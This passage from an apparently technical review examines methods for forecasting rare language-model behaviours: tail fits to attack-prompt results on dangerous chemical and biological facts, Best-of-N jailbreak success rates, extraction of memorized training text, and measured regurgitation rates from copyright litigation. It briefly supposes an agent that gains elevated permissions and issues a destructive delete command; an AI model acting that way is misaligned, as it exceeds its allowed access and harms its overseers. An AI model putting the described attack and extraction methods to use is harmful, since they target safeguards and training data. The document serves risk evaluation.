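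The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value follows one of three families of curves as the sample grows. For the Gumbel family, ln S approaches a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect this family by analogy with training, where a model's error falls along a straight line on logarithmic scales as training increases. They suggest that trying more prompts is a little like taking more training steps. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't prove that the tail is straight. If no prompt could raise the probability above 0.1, for example, the scores would have a ceiling, and a rising line would eventually exceed it.

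The fitted line forecasts three quantities: the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen value, and the chance that the behavior occurs at least once when each prompt gets one answer. This last chance is 1 − ∏(1 − p_i).

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main tests, the researchers chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 prompts about each. For each prompt, they measured how likely the tested model was to produce one specified sentence containing a key fact about the substance, or one keyword in that sentence given the words before it. They then hid most of the prompts and forecast the results for the hidden ones. The tested models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For comparison, the researchers fitted a log-normal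 curve to all the test prompts, which assumes that the scores ψ follow a normal distribution.

| Forecast | Event | Average log error, line | Average log error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | Specified sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | Keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| At least one occurrence | Specified sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |

A log error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, yet 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

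The line underestimated the worst prompt in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. The researchers treat 50% as unbiased, but their forecast is the threshold that one prompt in n exceeds. The highest of n prompts is above that threshold with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%. A perfect forecast of the threshold would therefore count as an underestimate about 63% of the time, so the line's tendency to overestimate is stronger than a comparison with 50% implies. In a separate experiment, the researchers found that overestimates grew as they extrapolated further.

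The line needs a reasonably large test. With 100 test prompts and a deployment of 10,000, its log error was 2.15, slightly worse than the log-normal curve's 2.10. With 1,000 test prompts, the line's error was 1.29 and the curve's was 2.03. The results for the largest deployments are less certain, because the 100,000 prompts contain only one separate deployment of 50,000 or more.

None of these tests extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. The longest worst-prompt forecast went from 100 prompts to 90,000, far short of a billion queries a day. Jones and colleagues point out that forecasting for a larger deployment requires only a slightly longer line on logarithmic axes, but a small error in the slope causes a larger forecast error as the line gets longer.

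Even rough forecasts can be useful. The researchers used them to choose which of two models should write attack prompts, where one model was better but 10 to 100 times as expensive. The forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the choice that was right more often. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

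### The same quantity as p_z

The probability of a specified sentence after a given prompt is the same kind of quantity as p_z, so the method could run unchanged on memorized passages, with each passage's prefix as the prompt and its suffix as the specified output.

This probability is an incomplete measure of harm because it leaves out every other wording of the same fact. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore counted any output containing the keyword, with 100 to 500 outputs sampled for each of 10,000 prompts. The average log error for the worst prompt was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for taking the highest value in the test set. However, these events were much more common, since with at most 500 samples per prompt, a probability far below 1 in 500 would usually show up as zero.

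Sampling adds its own error, because the prompts with the highest measured rates often rank highest by chance. Suppose that 10,000 prompts all have a true probability of 1% and a tester draws 100 outputs from each. The highest observed rate will usually be 6% or 7%, and a line through the ten highest rates would reflect only chance. Because p_z is exact, a test on memorized passages would show how much error comes from extrapolation alone.

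### Forecasts without a fitted tail

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast using their importance sampling estimates of harmful answers. They took 309 harmful requests, had another model reword each one 25 times, and randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to a test set and 70% to a simulated deployment. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

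1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if 0.1% of the test prompts exceed τ, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts exceeds it is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. The researchers took F directly from the test set instead of fitting a curve, and they report that the forecasts matched the simulated deployment well.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. With 25 rewordings per request, the chance that none of them was in the test set is 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500, so almost every "unseen" prompt reworded a request that the test set already covered. Keeping all rewordings of a request on the same side of the split would make the test harder and more realistic.

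The formula also can't extend beyond the worst prompt in the test set. Above that prompt's probability, F is 1 and the forecast risk is zero for any n. The formula therefore suits a deployment about as large as the test, but a much larger one needs a fitted tail. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using their estimates in place of the single specified sentence in the method of Jones and colleagues.

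### An earlier curve for planted secrets

Researchers had already fitted curves to tails in early work on memorization. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted canaries such as "The random number is 281265017" in the training data of small language models. The nine digits could have been any of a billion combinations. After training, the researchers ranked the combinations by the probability the model gave them and defined the canary's exposure as

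log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

A canary that ranks first among a billion candidates has an exposure of about 30, and one in the middle has an exposure of 1. Researchers, including Schwarzschild and colleagues, still use this measure.

Finding the canary's exact rank takes a billion probability calculations. A random sample of candidates is enough to estimate the rank unless it is near the top, in which case the sample will contain no candidate that beats the canary. To estimate how rare the canary's score was, Carlini and colleagues therefore fitted a skew-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve, to the sampled scores and calculated how much of the curve lay beyond it. Jones and colleagues do the reverse, estimating the score that corresponds to a given rarity.

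To check the fit, Carlini and colleagues computed one model's scores for all one billion candidates and found that the curve matched the histogram of those scores almost perfectly. They also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and found no significant difference in a sample of a million.

Both checks test the middle of the distribution more than its tail. With a million samples, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a difference at the 10% level only if the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds about 0.0012. A curve that put 10⁻⁴ of the candidates beyond the canary when the true share was 10⁻⁹ could easily pass. With all billion scores available, comparing the fitted and true ranks of the highest-scoring candidates would be a much stronger check.

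In this experiment, the top of the ranking also differed from the rest. The planted number came first, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, and the next eight candidates were all slight variations on it. Memorizing the planted number had raised the probabilities of similar numbers, placing them together in the extreme tail.

With a billion candidates, the true exposure can't exceed 30, but the estimated exposure can. Carlini and colleagues consider this useful because it distinguishes a canary that barely ranks first from one that is far ahead. However, an exposure of 40 would mean ranking first among about a trillion candidates, so it can't be a literal estimate of a rank among a billion.

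### Repeated attempts at the same requests

A deployment can also grow because users repeatedly try the same requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the share of harmful requests that will fail on all N tries. They assume that the success probability θ varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β.

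A request fails N times in a row with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ C × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole, and C doesn't depend on N. The power of N has a simple explanation. After N tries, most of the requests without a success have a θ below about 1/N, and a Beta distribution puts a share roughly proportional to (1/N)^α in that range.

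Suppose 20% of requests have had no success after 100 tries and α is 0.4. The forecast share still without a success is then 20% × 10^(−0.4), or 8%, after 1,000 tries and 0.5% after a million. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to forecast the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A baseline that treated each request's observed success rate as exact had an error of 12.04 points.

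That is an extrapolation by one order of magnitude. Extrapolating further depends on the shape of the distribution near zero, which is hard to learn from 100 tries because a θ of 10⁻⁴ and a θ of 10⁻⁹ both usually give no successes. Suppose 5% of requests can never succeed. The share without a success could still be 20% after 100 tries and 8% after 1,000, as in the example, but after a million tries it would be at least 5% instead of the extrapolated 0.5%. The researchers give a version of the formula with an extra parameter for requests that never succeed, but a small test can hardly distinguish these from requests that succeed once in a million tries.

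Known values of p_z would test the assumed shape directly. For K passages, the exact share that a user would not have extracted after N tries is

(1/K) ∑ (1 − p_z)^N,

which a tester can calculate for any N without generating text. The tester could simulate 100 tries per passage from the known probabilities, fit α and β to the simulated successes, and compare the forecasts with the exact shares at a thousand, a million and a billion tries. A plot would also help. If the Beta distribution is right, the share of passages with a p_z below x should follow a straight line with slope α on logarithmic scales as x approaches zero.

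The simple formula will probably fail on memorized text. With top-k sampling, most of the Enron emails had a p_z of exactly zero on Pythia 2.8B, so no number of tries would produce them. In that case, the tester would at least know the value of the extra parameter. Without top-k, every p_z is positive, but a value of 10⁻³⁰ is effectively zero for any number of tries a user could make.

Passing this test would not support the line through the ten worst prompts, because the share of prompts without a success after many tries depends on the prompts with the lowest probabilities, while the line depends on those with the highest.

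### Counting passages that have not appeared yet

Researchers can also extrapolate to estimate how many different memorized passages a model could produce if it ran forever. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) prompted open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and had each generate a billion tokens. They counted the distinct 50-token strings that also appeared in the training data, then tried to estimate how many more the models could produce.

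Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing N fish, later catching K more, and counting the L that are already marked. The estimated population is NK/L. The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. This assumption fails when the method is applied to memorized strings, because models produce some of them far more often than others. The common strings tend to appear in both samples, which raises L and makes the estimate too low.

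Nasr and colleagues therefore used the Good–Turing method, which doesn't need that assumption. In its basic form, it estimates the chance that the next observation will be new as the share of observations so far that occurred exactly once. If a model has produced 1,000 memorized strings, counting repeats, and 400 of them appeared only once, the chance that the next one is new is about 40%. To look further ahead, they drew a simulated next observation from the estimated probabilities, updated the counts and repeated the process many times.

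A billion tokens generated by GPT-Neo 6B contained 591,475 distinct memorized strings, from which the researchers extrapolated a total of about 3.6 million. They then generated 500 times as much text and found more than 30 million, over eight times the forecast. They describe the forecast as a lower bound. It was a better lower bound than other standard methods gave, but a poor estimate of the total.

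The forecasts also ranked two models incorrectly. After a billion tokens, Pythia 1.4B had produced more distinct strings than GPT-Neo 6B, and its extrapolated total of 4.4 million was also higher. In much longer runs, Pythia began to run out of new strings sooner, and GPT-Neo overtook it.

The method fails for deployments much larger than the test because a sample contains almost no information about strings much rarer than those it includes. Suppose that half of a model's memorized outputs come from a large pool of equally rare strings. A sample of 1,000 memorized outputs will include about 500 from this pool, nearly all different, whether the pool contains a million strings or a billion. The Good–Turing estimate for the next output is right in both cases, but the size of the pool can't be determined from the sample. ChatGPT was an extreme case. Of the more than 10,000 distinct memorized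 strings researchers extracted from it, over 93% appeared only once.

Known probabilities would make it possible to check such forecasts without generating billions of tokens. Imagine that each query uses a random prefix from a list of K passages, and that only that passage's own suffix counts as a match. The expected number of distinct passages after N queries is then

∑ [1 − (1 − p_z/K)^N],

where the sum runs over all the passages. A tester could simulate a short run, apply the Good–Turing method to the simulated counts, and compare its forecasts with this formula at any distance.

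### A test that withholds the tail

The tests so far covered at most three orders of magnitude because each prompt required new text or a new set of samples. Training data already contains an enormous supply of prompts. At the speed that *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports for Pythia 1B, ten million passages would take about 42 hours on four data-center processors. A test could work like this:

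1. Draw ten million 100-token passages from public training data, with at most one from any document, and remove near copies. Compute p_z for each at temperature 1 without top-k.
2. Record the values of p_z that one passage in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million exceed. Only about ten passages lie above the last of these, so an even rarer threshold would be too uncertain to use as a reference.
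3. Draw 1,000 small test sets of 100 passages each, and another 1,000 sets of 1,000 passages. Give each forecasting method one set at a time and withhold everything else.
4. Forecast the three thresholds with the fitted line, with a log-normal curve, and with the highest value in the small set as a simple baseline.
5. Report log₁₀(q/p) with its sign, where q is the forecast and p the recorded threshold, separately for each size of test set and each threshold.

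A forecast from 100 passages to one in a million extends the range by a factor of 10,000, compared with at most 900 in the worst-prompt tests by Jones and colleagues.

Forecasting thresholds instead of the single worst passage also makes the results depend much less on chance. In the worked example, even if the line is exactly right, the worst of 100,000 prompts will have a probability between 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ and 4.7 × 10⁻³ in 90% of deployments. Some of the error that Jones and colleagues measured must come from this randomness, but their figures don't show how much.

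### What makes the line fail

Mixed populations are probably the most serious problem. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984* but little of most other books. Suppose that one passage in 10,000 comes from a memorized book and has a p_z above 0.1, while 1% of the ordinary passages exceed 10⁻⁴⁰ and 0.1% exceed 10⁻³⁶. A test set of 1,000 passages has a 90% chance of containing nothing from the memorized book. A line fitted to the ordinary passages would then put the threshold for the top one in 100,000 at about 10⁻²⁹, when the true threshold is above 0.1. The fit could still look excellent, because the ordinary passages might follow a straight line.

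A single book can also be a mixture of different groups of passages. Phi 4 was not trained on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and the book's only passages above the 0.001 threshold were widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. A tester who knows about such groups can sample each one separately, but testers may not know before a deployment that a dangerous group exists.

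Duplicated passages make the evidence look stronger than it is. If a tester slides a window through a book in steps of ten characters, the ten highest values may all come from one famous sentence and provide little more information than a single point. Because repetition strengthens memorization, duplicates also tend to be concentrated in the tail, where the line is fitted. Copies shared between the test set and the withheld passages make forecasts look better than they would be on new text. Removing duplicates solves both problems but changes the population, so the forecast no longer applies to users who mostly paste in popular passages.

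Even with ten independent points, the best possible estimate of the slope has a standard error of about a third, assuming that the tail is straight. In the worked example, changing the slope by one standard error in either direction moves the forecast for the top one in 100,000 from 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ or 1.5 × 10⁻³. Using the 100 highest values instead would reduce the random error, but with a test set of 1,000 it would bring in prompts from the top tenth, where the line may not yet be straight. A tester could find out how many points work best by comparing forecasts with withheld values.

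A forecast also depends on the new prompts resembling the old ones. Jones and colleagues kept the source of the prompts the same, and they note that real attackers would adapt to the model. When Angell and colleagues tested 25 rewordings of one request, the most effective raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19. Direct sampling confirmed the general pattern on 100 requests to Llama-3.1-8B. With 100 outputs per prompt, the original wording produced at least one harmful answer for 11% of the requests, and the most effective rewording did so for 61%.

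With memorized text, a tester can change the prompts in a controlled way by fitting the line with 50-token prefixes and comparing it with the exact probabilities for 200-token prefixes. The difference is unlikely to be a uniform shift that one correction could fix. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and longer prefixes made most of the book extractable, but some long stretches stayed below the threshold even with 800 tokens of context.

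## How often models repeat training text in ordinary use

The calculation of p_z starts from the exact opening of a training passage, which few users type. Most ask for things like a cover letter or help with a spreadsheet, and any training text in the answer is there by accident. Tests with prefixes measure what training text someone could extract from a model, so measuring what people actually receive requires tests with ordinary requests.

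A passage can have a high extraction probability and still add little to the regurgitation rate, the share of all outputs that repeat training text. Suppose a model repeats a passage half the time after its true prefix and almost never otherwise. The extraction probability is 0.5, but if one prompt in ten million contains that prefix, the passage adds only about 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the regurgitation rate. The rate therefore depends on what people type as well as on what the model has memorized.

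### Code suggestions at GitHub

GitHub (2021) published an early measurement from real work. Nearly 300 employees had tried Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, and the study covered the 453,780 Python suggestions it gave them. A program flagged every suggestion that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with the training code. Each bracket and punctuation mark counted as a word, so 60 words is about six lines. Code the user had already written also counted toward the 60.

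The program flagged 473 suggestions, or 0.1%. Sorting them by hand removed 288 that nearly duplicated other flagged suggestions, and 144 that were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the obvious way to do a common task. GitHub called the other 41 recitations, about one for every ten weeks that an employee used the tool. All 41 appeared in at least ten files of public code, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. Most recitations came near the start of a file, where Copilot had little context. It once began an empty file with a standard software license that had appeared some 700,000 times in training.

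The 41 recitations make up 0.009% of suggestions, less than a tenth of the share that the program flagged. Most of the difference comes from removing near repeats. That makes sense for counting distinct recitations, but a rate per suggestion should include every repeat that users receive. GitHub estimates that about 17% of all flagged suggestions were recitations, which gives a rate of about 0.018% of suggestions.

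### Ordinary requests to chatbots

For *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 everyday writing requests, such as one for a travel blog post about Rwanda. The companies don't disclose their training data, so the researchers searched for the models' output in ten terabytes of web text from before March 2022. They discounted any text that a model could have copied from the prompt, such as a quotation the user wanted an essay about.

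Depending on the model, between 7% and 15% of the average response consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that appear word for word online. That sounds like a lot of copying, but "It is important to note that there are a number of" is exactly 50 characters long. The share of responses with a match falls steeply as the minimum length rises:

| Minimum length of the match | Share of responses |
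|---|---|
| 30 characters | Almost all |
| 100 characters | About 2.5% |
| 1,000 characters | About 0.01% |

The last figure is only a rough one. If each model answered each request once, 0.01% is about four responses.

Two comparisons help separate memorization from stock phrases. People who wrote stories and explanations for the same prompts usually produced no 50-character match at all, so ordinary English phrasing alone does not explain the models' matches. Some human movie reviews did have very long matches, because their writers had plagiarized them. The researchers also asked the models for news articles about real events. The overlap was almost twice as high for events that the models could have read about in training as for later ones. Roughly half of the overlap in news writing therefore seems to come from phrases that would appear in any article.

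Requests for explanatory writing produced three to ten times as much overlap as requests for creative writing, and the average for encyclopedia entries was over 27%. The same model would therefore have a higher rate in a homework helper than in a story generator. The researchers also found similar rates in about 73,000 real conversations with older models, taken from two public collections.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

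A copyright dispute has produced much larger samples. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and the case is now before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, along with those of other publishers and authors. One point of dispute is how often ChatGPT reproduces the plaintiffs' work.

The publishers asked for 120 million conversation logs from December 2022 through November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and proposed 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample, citing its users' privacy. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of the logs contained relevant outputs, which would make at least 99.99% irrelevant. It offered to search for the relevant conversations itself. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million in anonymized form (Bloomberg Law,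 *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit*, 2025). Stein upheld her decision in January 2026 (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*).

The full sample is better for measuring a rate, because a search by one side finds only the kinds of copying that side looks for, and nobody else can check what the search missed.

OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which is one party's account, reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 conversations with verbatim text from the publishers' articles, a rate of 0.00012%. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. In its brief against the authors, OpenAI (2026) reports 14 verbatim or near-verbatim matches with 212 books, or 0.00007% of conversations. The logs contain 95 million separate outputs, so the rate per output is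 about 0.000015%. All but two of the 14 matches were 32 words or shorter, and the longest was 122 words.

With 24 matches, random error alone gives the estimated rate a 95% range of about 0.8 to 1.8 per million conversations. Analyzing the 120 million logs that the publishers first wanted would have cut the relative standard error from 20% to about 8%.

If the 20 million logs had contained no matches, the 3/N rule would have put the rate below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one conversation in 6.7 million. There could still be up to about 150 matches in every billion conversations, or 25 if a sample of 120 million had contained none. Both limits are for all the plaintiffs' works combined, and they hold only if the sample was random and the search missed no matches.

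The publishers dispute that the sample was random. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and substituted other logs for about 10% of those selected for the sample. They say the substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages. They also complain that OpenAI first delivered the logs with more than 19 billion redactions, although it later supplied a version with fewer. Even a single redacted word can hide copying by breaking up a long match.

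The substitutions alone would probably not change the estimated rate of memorized text much. For the true rate to be ten times the measured one, the missing tenth of the logs would have needed a rate 91 times that of the rest. The wider deletions are harder to assess because they included conversations that users had chosen to delete or not to save, and people may use ChatGPT differently when they don't want a record.

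On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers asked the court to decide central issues without a trial. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the publishers left claims about ChatGPT's outputs out of their request because the court had not yet ruled on sanctions. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that Judge Stein had not decided the requests by November 2.

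### Why the rates differ so much

Microsoft has released figures for its chatbot, also called Copilot, from 8.2 million conversations that mentioned the publishers' websites. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, reports that 24 responses shared at least 30 words with one of the books, and 59,545 logs shared at least 16 words with news text.

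The shorter minimum explains some of that gap, but the source of the text probably matters more. The news count covers text that Copilot had looked up to answer the question, so the model could copy it directly from the page. Such copying may matter in court, but it isn't evidence of memorization. The way Microsoft chose the conversations also favored news over books.

| Source | What counts as a match | Rate |
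|---|---|---|
| Aerni and colleagues | 100 characters from any web page searched | 2.5% of responses |
| Abu-Fadel, on Microsoft's news figures | 16 words from news text the chatbot had looked up | 0.7% of selected conversations |
| GitHub | 60 code "words" from the training code | 0.1% of suggestions |
| Aerni and colleagues | 1,000 characters from any web page searched | 0.01% of responses |
| Abu-Fadel, on Microsoft's book figures | 30 words from any of 212 books | 0.0003% of selected conversations |
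| OpenAI, news | Verbatim text from the publishers' articles | 0.00012% of conversations |
| OpenAI, books | Verbatim or near-verbatim text from 212 books | 0.00007% of conversations |

The highest of these rates is more than 30,000 times the lowest, but they may all be right because they count different things. Aerni and colleagues counted matches with anything in a huge collection of web text, including legal boilerplate and song lyrics, while the experts in the lawsuits counted only matches with the plaintiffs' works. OpenAI's figures therefore leave out other training text that ChatGPT repeats, so the overall rate must be higher.

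### What a product adds to a model

The software around a language model can change the regurgitation rate even if the model stays the same. Microsoft (2026) compares the model to an engine, which nobody can drive without the rest of the car. After GitHub's study found that many recitations occurred in nearly empty files, Copilot stopped making suggestions in such files.

OpenAI says it removes duplicates from the training data, trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and checks their output with a Bloom filter, a compact record of a list of sequences. The filter never misses a sequence on its list but occasionally flags one that isn't there. OpenAI filled the list with sequences that its models had seemed prone to repeat in internal tests.

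OpenAI cites the low rate in the logs as evidence that these measures work. But the rate would also be low if users rarely asked for such text, so the logs can't show how much the measures contribute. OpenAI's expert also collected more than 68,000 outputs from prompts about 710 of the articles and found no regurgitation. Even if all those outputs were independent, that result would only put the rate for such prompts below about one in 23,000, which is 37 times the rate in the logs. Determined testers can still get long passages out of commercial models. OpenAI acknowledges that the authors' expert obtained 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones* after more than 5.3 million prompts.

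A p_z from a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, can therefore be very different from the chance that a product's user sees the passage. A developer could still calculate that chance by first computing the passage's probability on the finished model after the full prompt, including the system prompt (the instructions that the company places before the user's message). If the filter always treats the same text the same way, the chance that the user receives the passage is either that probability or, if the filter blocks the passage, zero.

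Near copies complicate this because a filter may block some versions of a passage and let others through. For the *Gatsby* passage on Llama 1 13B, the chance of producing a copy within five edits on the first attempt is at least 0.716 without a filter. A filter that blocked only the exact suffix would lower that chance to at least 0.573.

### Using ordinary prompts to test estimators

Ordinary prompts would make a test of estimators more realistic, and a program can still check the outputs for matches. However, the exact probability of a match is usually not known for each prompt. A log records only one answer to each request, so the 24 matches give an overall rate but don't show whether they came from rare prompts that often produce matches or common prompts that rarely do.

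A tester with an open model and its training data could learn more by sampling many answers to each of a few thousand real prompts. The tester could then adjust how rare the event is by changing the minimum match length. Match lengths could also serve as stages for splitting. Aerni and colleagues found a 1,000-character match in about one in 250 of the responses that had a 100-character match, so a splitting method could copy the partial answers that had reached 100 characters and continue from there. The reference value would still have to come from direct sampling, which limits the test to fairly common events.

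For a short list of known passages, the tester could measure much smaller probabilities than by counting copies if they extended Yang and colleagues' first-appearance sum from single tokens to whole passages. A few unusual prompts could still dominate the average, as they can with randomly drawn prompts. The computation required also grows with the number of passages, so this method isn't feasible for an entire training set.

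## Does accuracy on memorized text predict accuracy on harmful behavior?

A developer who tests an estimator on memorized passages ultimately wants to estimate other probabilities, such as the chance that a model helps someone make a poison. This assumes that if the estimator is accurate on probabilities the developer can check, it can also be trusted on those nobody can check.

### The case for the inference

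Reciting a passage and giving a harmful answer are events in the same output distribution. The probability of each is a sum over token sequences, so an estimator can use the same weights, the same stages and mostly the same code for both. The two also cover a similar range of probabilities. Angell and colleagues estimated chances of a harmful answer from 0.45 down to 5.0 × 10⁻¹², though they could not confirm the lowest values. The known values of p_z cover that whole range.

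Failing the test should count for more than passing it. If an estimator gets known answers wrong, we lose the main reason to believe its other answers. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of the estimators that work on harmful behavior pass, and so do 60% of those that don't. If an estimator had a 50% chance of working on harmful behavior before the test, a pass raises that chance to 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%.

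The method of Angell and colleagues is an exception. They build their proposal from the difference between a model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples. This works because harmful answers share a direction in the model's activations. Two passages from unrelated documents may not share one, so the method could do badly on memorized text and still work well on harmful behavior.

### Many wordings and many steps

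Accuracy on memorized text may not predict accuracy on harmful behavior, because a passage is one string, while harmful behavior can be worded in countless ways. Tests can partly address this by counting near copies, or any of several hundred continuations, as the event. But these tests don't involve choosing a search signal, as estimating harmful behavior does, because the known passage serves as the signal.

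Yang and colleagues argue that a signal must favor every output that counts as the event, though it may favor other outputs too. They imagine an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A signal that rewards any delete command also rewards attempts without the permissions, but this only wastes samples. If the signal rewards just one form of the command, the other forms could be so rare under the proposal that the estimate is usually far too low.

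Testers can use memorized text to measure how much an incomplete signal biases an estimate. For example, a tester could define an event as any of 200 known continuations but build the signal from only 100 of them. If the other 100 carry 40% of the event's probability and the proposal almost never produces them, a typical estimate will be about 40% too low. Repeating this with different omissions would show how much each method depends on a complete signal, though not how complete any signal for harmful behavior is.

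The timing of the rare part also matters. Once a model has begun a firmly memorized passage, the rest can be almost certain, as when Llama 3.1 70B continued *Harry Potter* from its opening words. Harmful conduct may instead build up over many decisions. Consider two events with a probability of 10⁻⁶:

- A 50-token passage has one token with a probability of 10⁻⁵, and its other tokens average 0.954.
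- A harmful plan has 12 steps, each with a probability of 0.316 given the steps before it.

With 1,000 runs per stage, splitting would fail on the passage 99% of the time because no run would produce the rare token. If all partial plans at the same stage were equally promising, its relative standard error on the plan would be about 16%. The passage is easier than the plan for importance sampling, because the proposal has to change the probability of only one token by much. The method that is more accurate on such passages could therefore be less accurate on harmful plans.

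Teacher forcing gives the probability of every token, so the tester can calculate how much of −log p_z comes from the least likely one. That share is 83% for the passage above, compared with 8% for each step of the plan. To avoid this problem, the tester can select passages where the improbability is more evenly spread.

No selection of passages can reproduce an agent's interactions with the outside world. Williams and colleagues note that a single agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls, whose results depend on files and networks. Wu and Hilton acknowledge a similar gap in their own test. They point out that a filter could easily block a dangerous single token, whereas the behaviors people worry about probably involve long sequences of outputs or actions.

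Angell and colleagues explain how to extend importance sampling to a conversation by adding a simulated user. The weight includes only the model's turns, because the simulated user responds the same way to the proposal as to the original model. But if real users would respond differently, the estimate will be wrong, and the error can't be detected from the weights.

### When false alarms outnumber real harm

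A program can check a memorized passage without error, but harm needs a judge. Let θ be the true rate of harm, r the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out in different notation, the judge then flags outputs at a rate of

θr + (1 − θ)f.

Suppose that θ is 10⁻⁶, f is 10⁻⁴ and r is 0.9. Ten million outputs would on average look like this:

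| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful outputs | 9 | 1 |
| 9,999,990 harmless outputs | 1,000 | 9,998,990 |

The judge flags 1.009 × 10⁻⁴ of the outputs, about 100 times the true rate, and over 99% of its flags are wrong. A perfect estimator would also return 1.009 × 10⁻⁴, because that is the probability of a flag. If the true rate doubled, the flagged rate would rise by less than 1%.

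False alarms distort estimates of rare events far more than misses do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the relative error as roughly f/θ − (1 − r + f), where f is the false-alarm rate, θ is the true rate of the event, and r is the share of events the judge catches. Here that is 100 minus 0.1. Misses matter more as the event becomes more common. In an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it above that. By the same calculation, the judge in the table overstates harm rates below about one in 1,000 and understates higher ones.

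The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, solves the formula for θ:

θ = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f).

Correcting for f works well when θ is much larger than f. In this example, θ is much smaller than f, so small errors in measuring f cause large errors in the estimate of θ. A tester who measured f as 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ would get a negative rate, and one who measured it as 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ would get a rate 12 times too high. Measuring f precisely enough to get θ within 10% would take about 12 billion human-labeled outputs.

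Reading only the flagged outputs takes far less work. People could check all 1,009 flags and find the nine real cases, for an estimate of 9 × 10⁻⁷. A more precise estimate would take more reading, since finding 100 real cases would require checking about 11,000 flags. Importance sampling does not automatically reduce this work, because a proposal aimed at flagged outputs may produce mostly false alarms. Some false alarms may still be worth knowing about. In the content moderation study, the outputs that the judge wrongly flagged were usually borderline.

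People who read only the flagged outputs can't find harm that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges for agents that handle customer transactions, found that the judges caught about a fifth of failure patterns. With such a judge, a flagged rate of 10% could mean a true rate from 29% to 56%, depending on the false alarms. A flagged rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people have measured how much the judge misses. If they knew that it caught 20% of harmful outputs, the 3/N rule would become 15/N.

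Defining the event as the judge's verdict could avoid the issue. Wu and Hilton suggest this for buggy code, where the event occurs if GPT-4, asked whether the code contains bugs, ends its response with "YES". The probability is then well defined, but it is the probability that GPT-4 reports bugs, which may differ from the probability that the code contains them.

The strongest reply is that memorized text separates the estimator's errors from the judge's. If an estimator gets known values of p_z wrong, a better judge would not fix it. The tester can also add artificial errors to the string match, for instance by using a hash of each output's text to flag one in 10,000 non-matching outputs, and then check whether a correction recovers the right answer. Real judges' errors are probably less random, so they would be harder to correct.

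### Prompts outside the test

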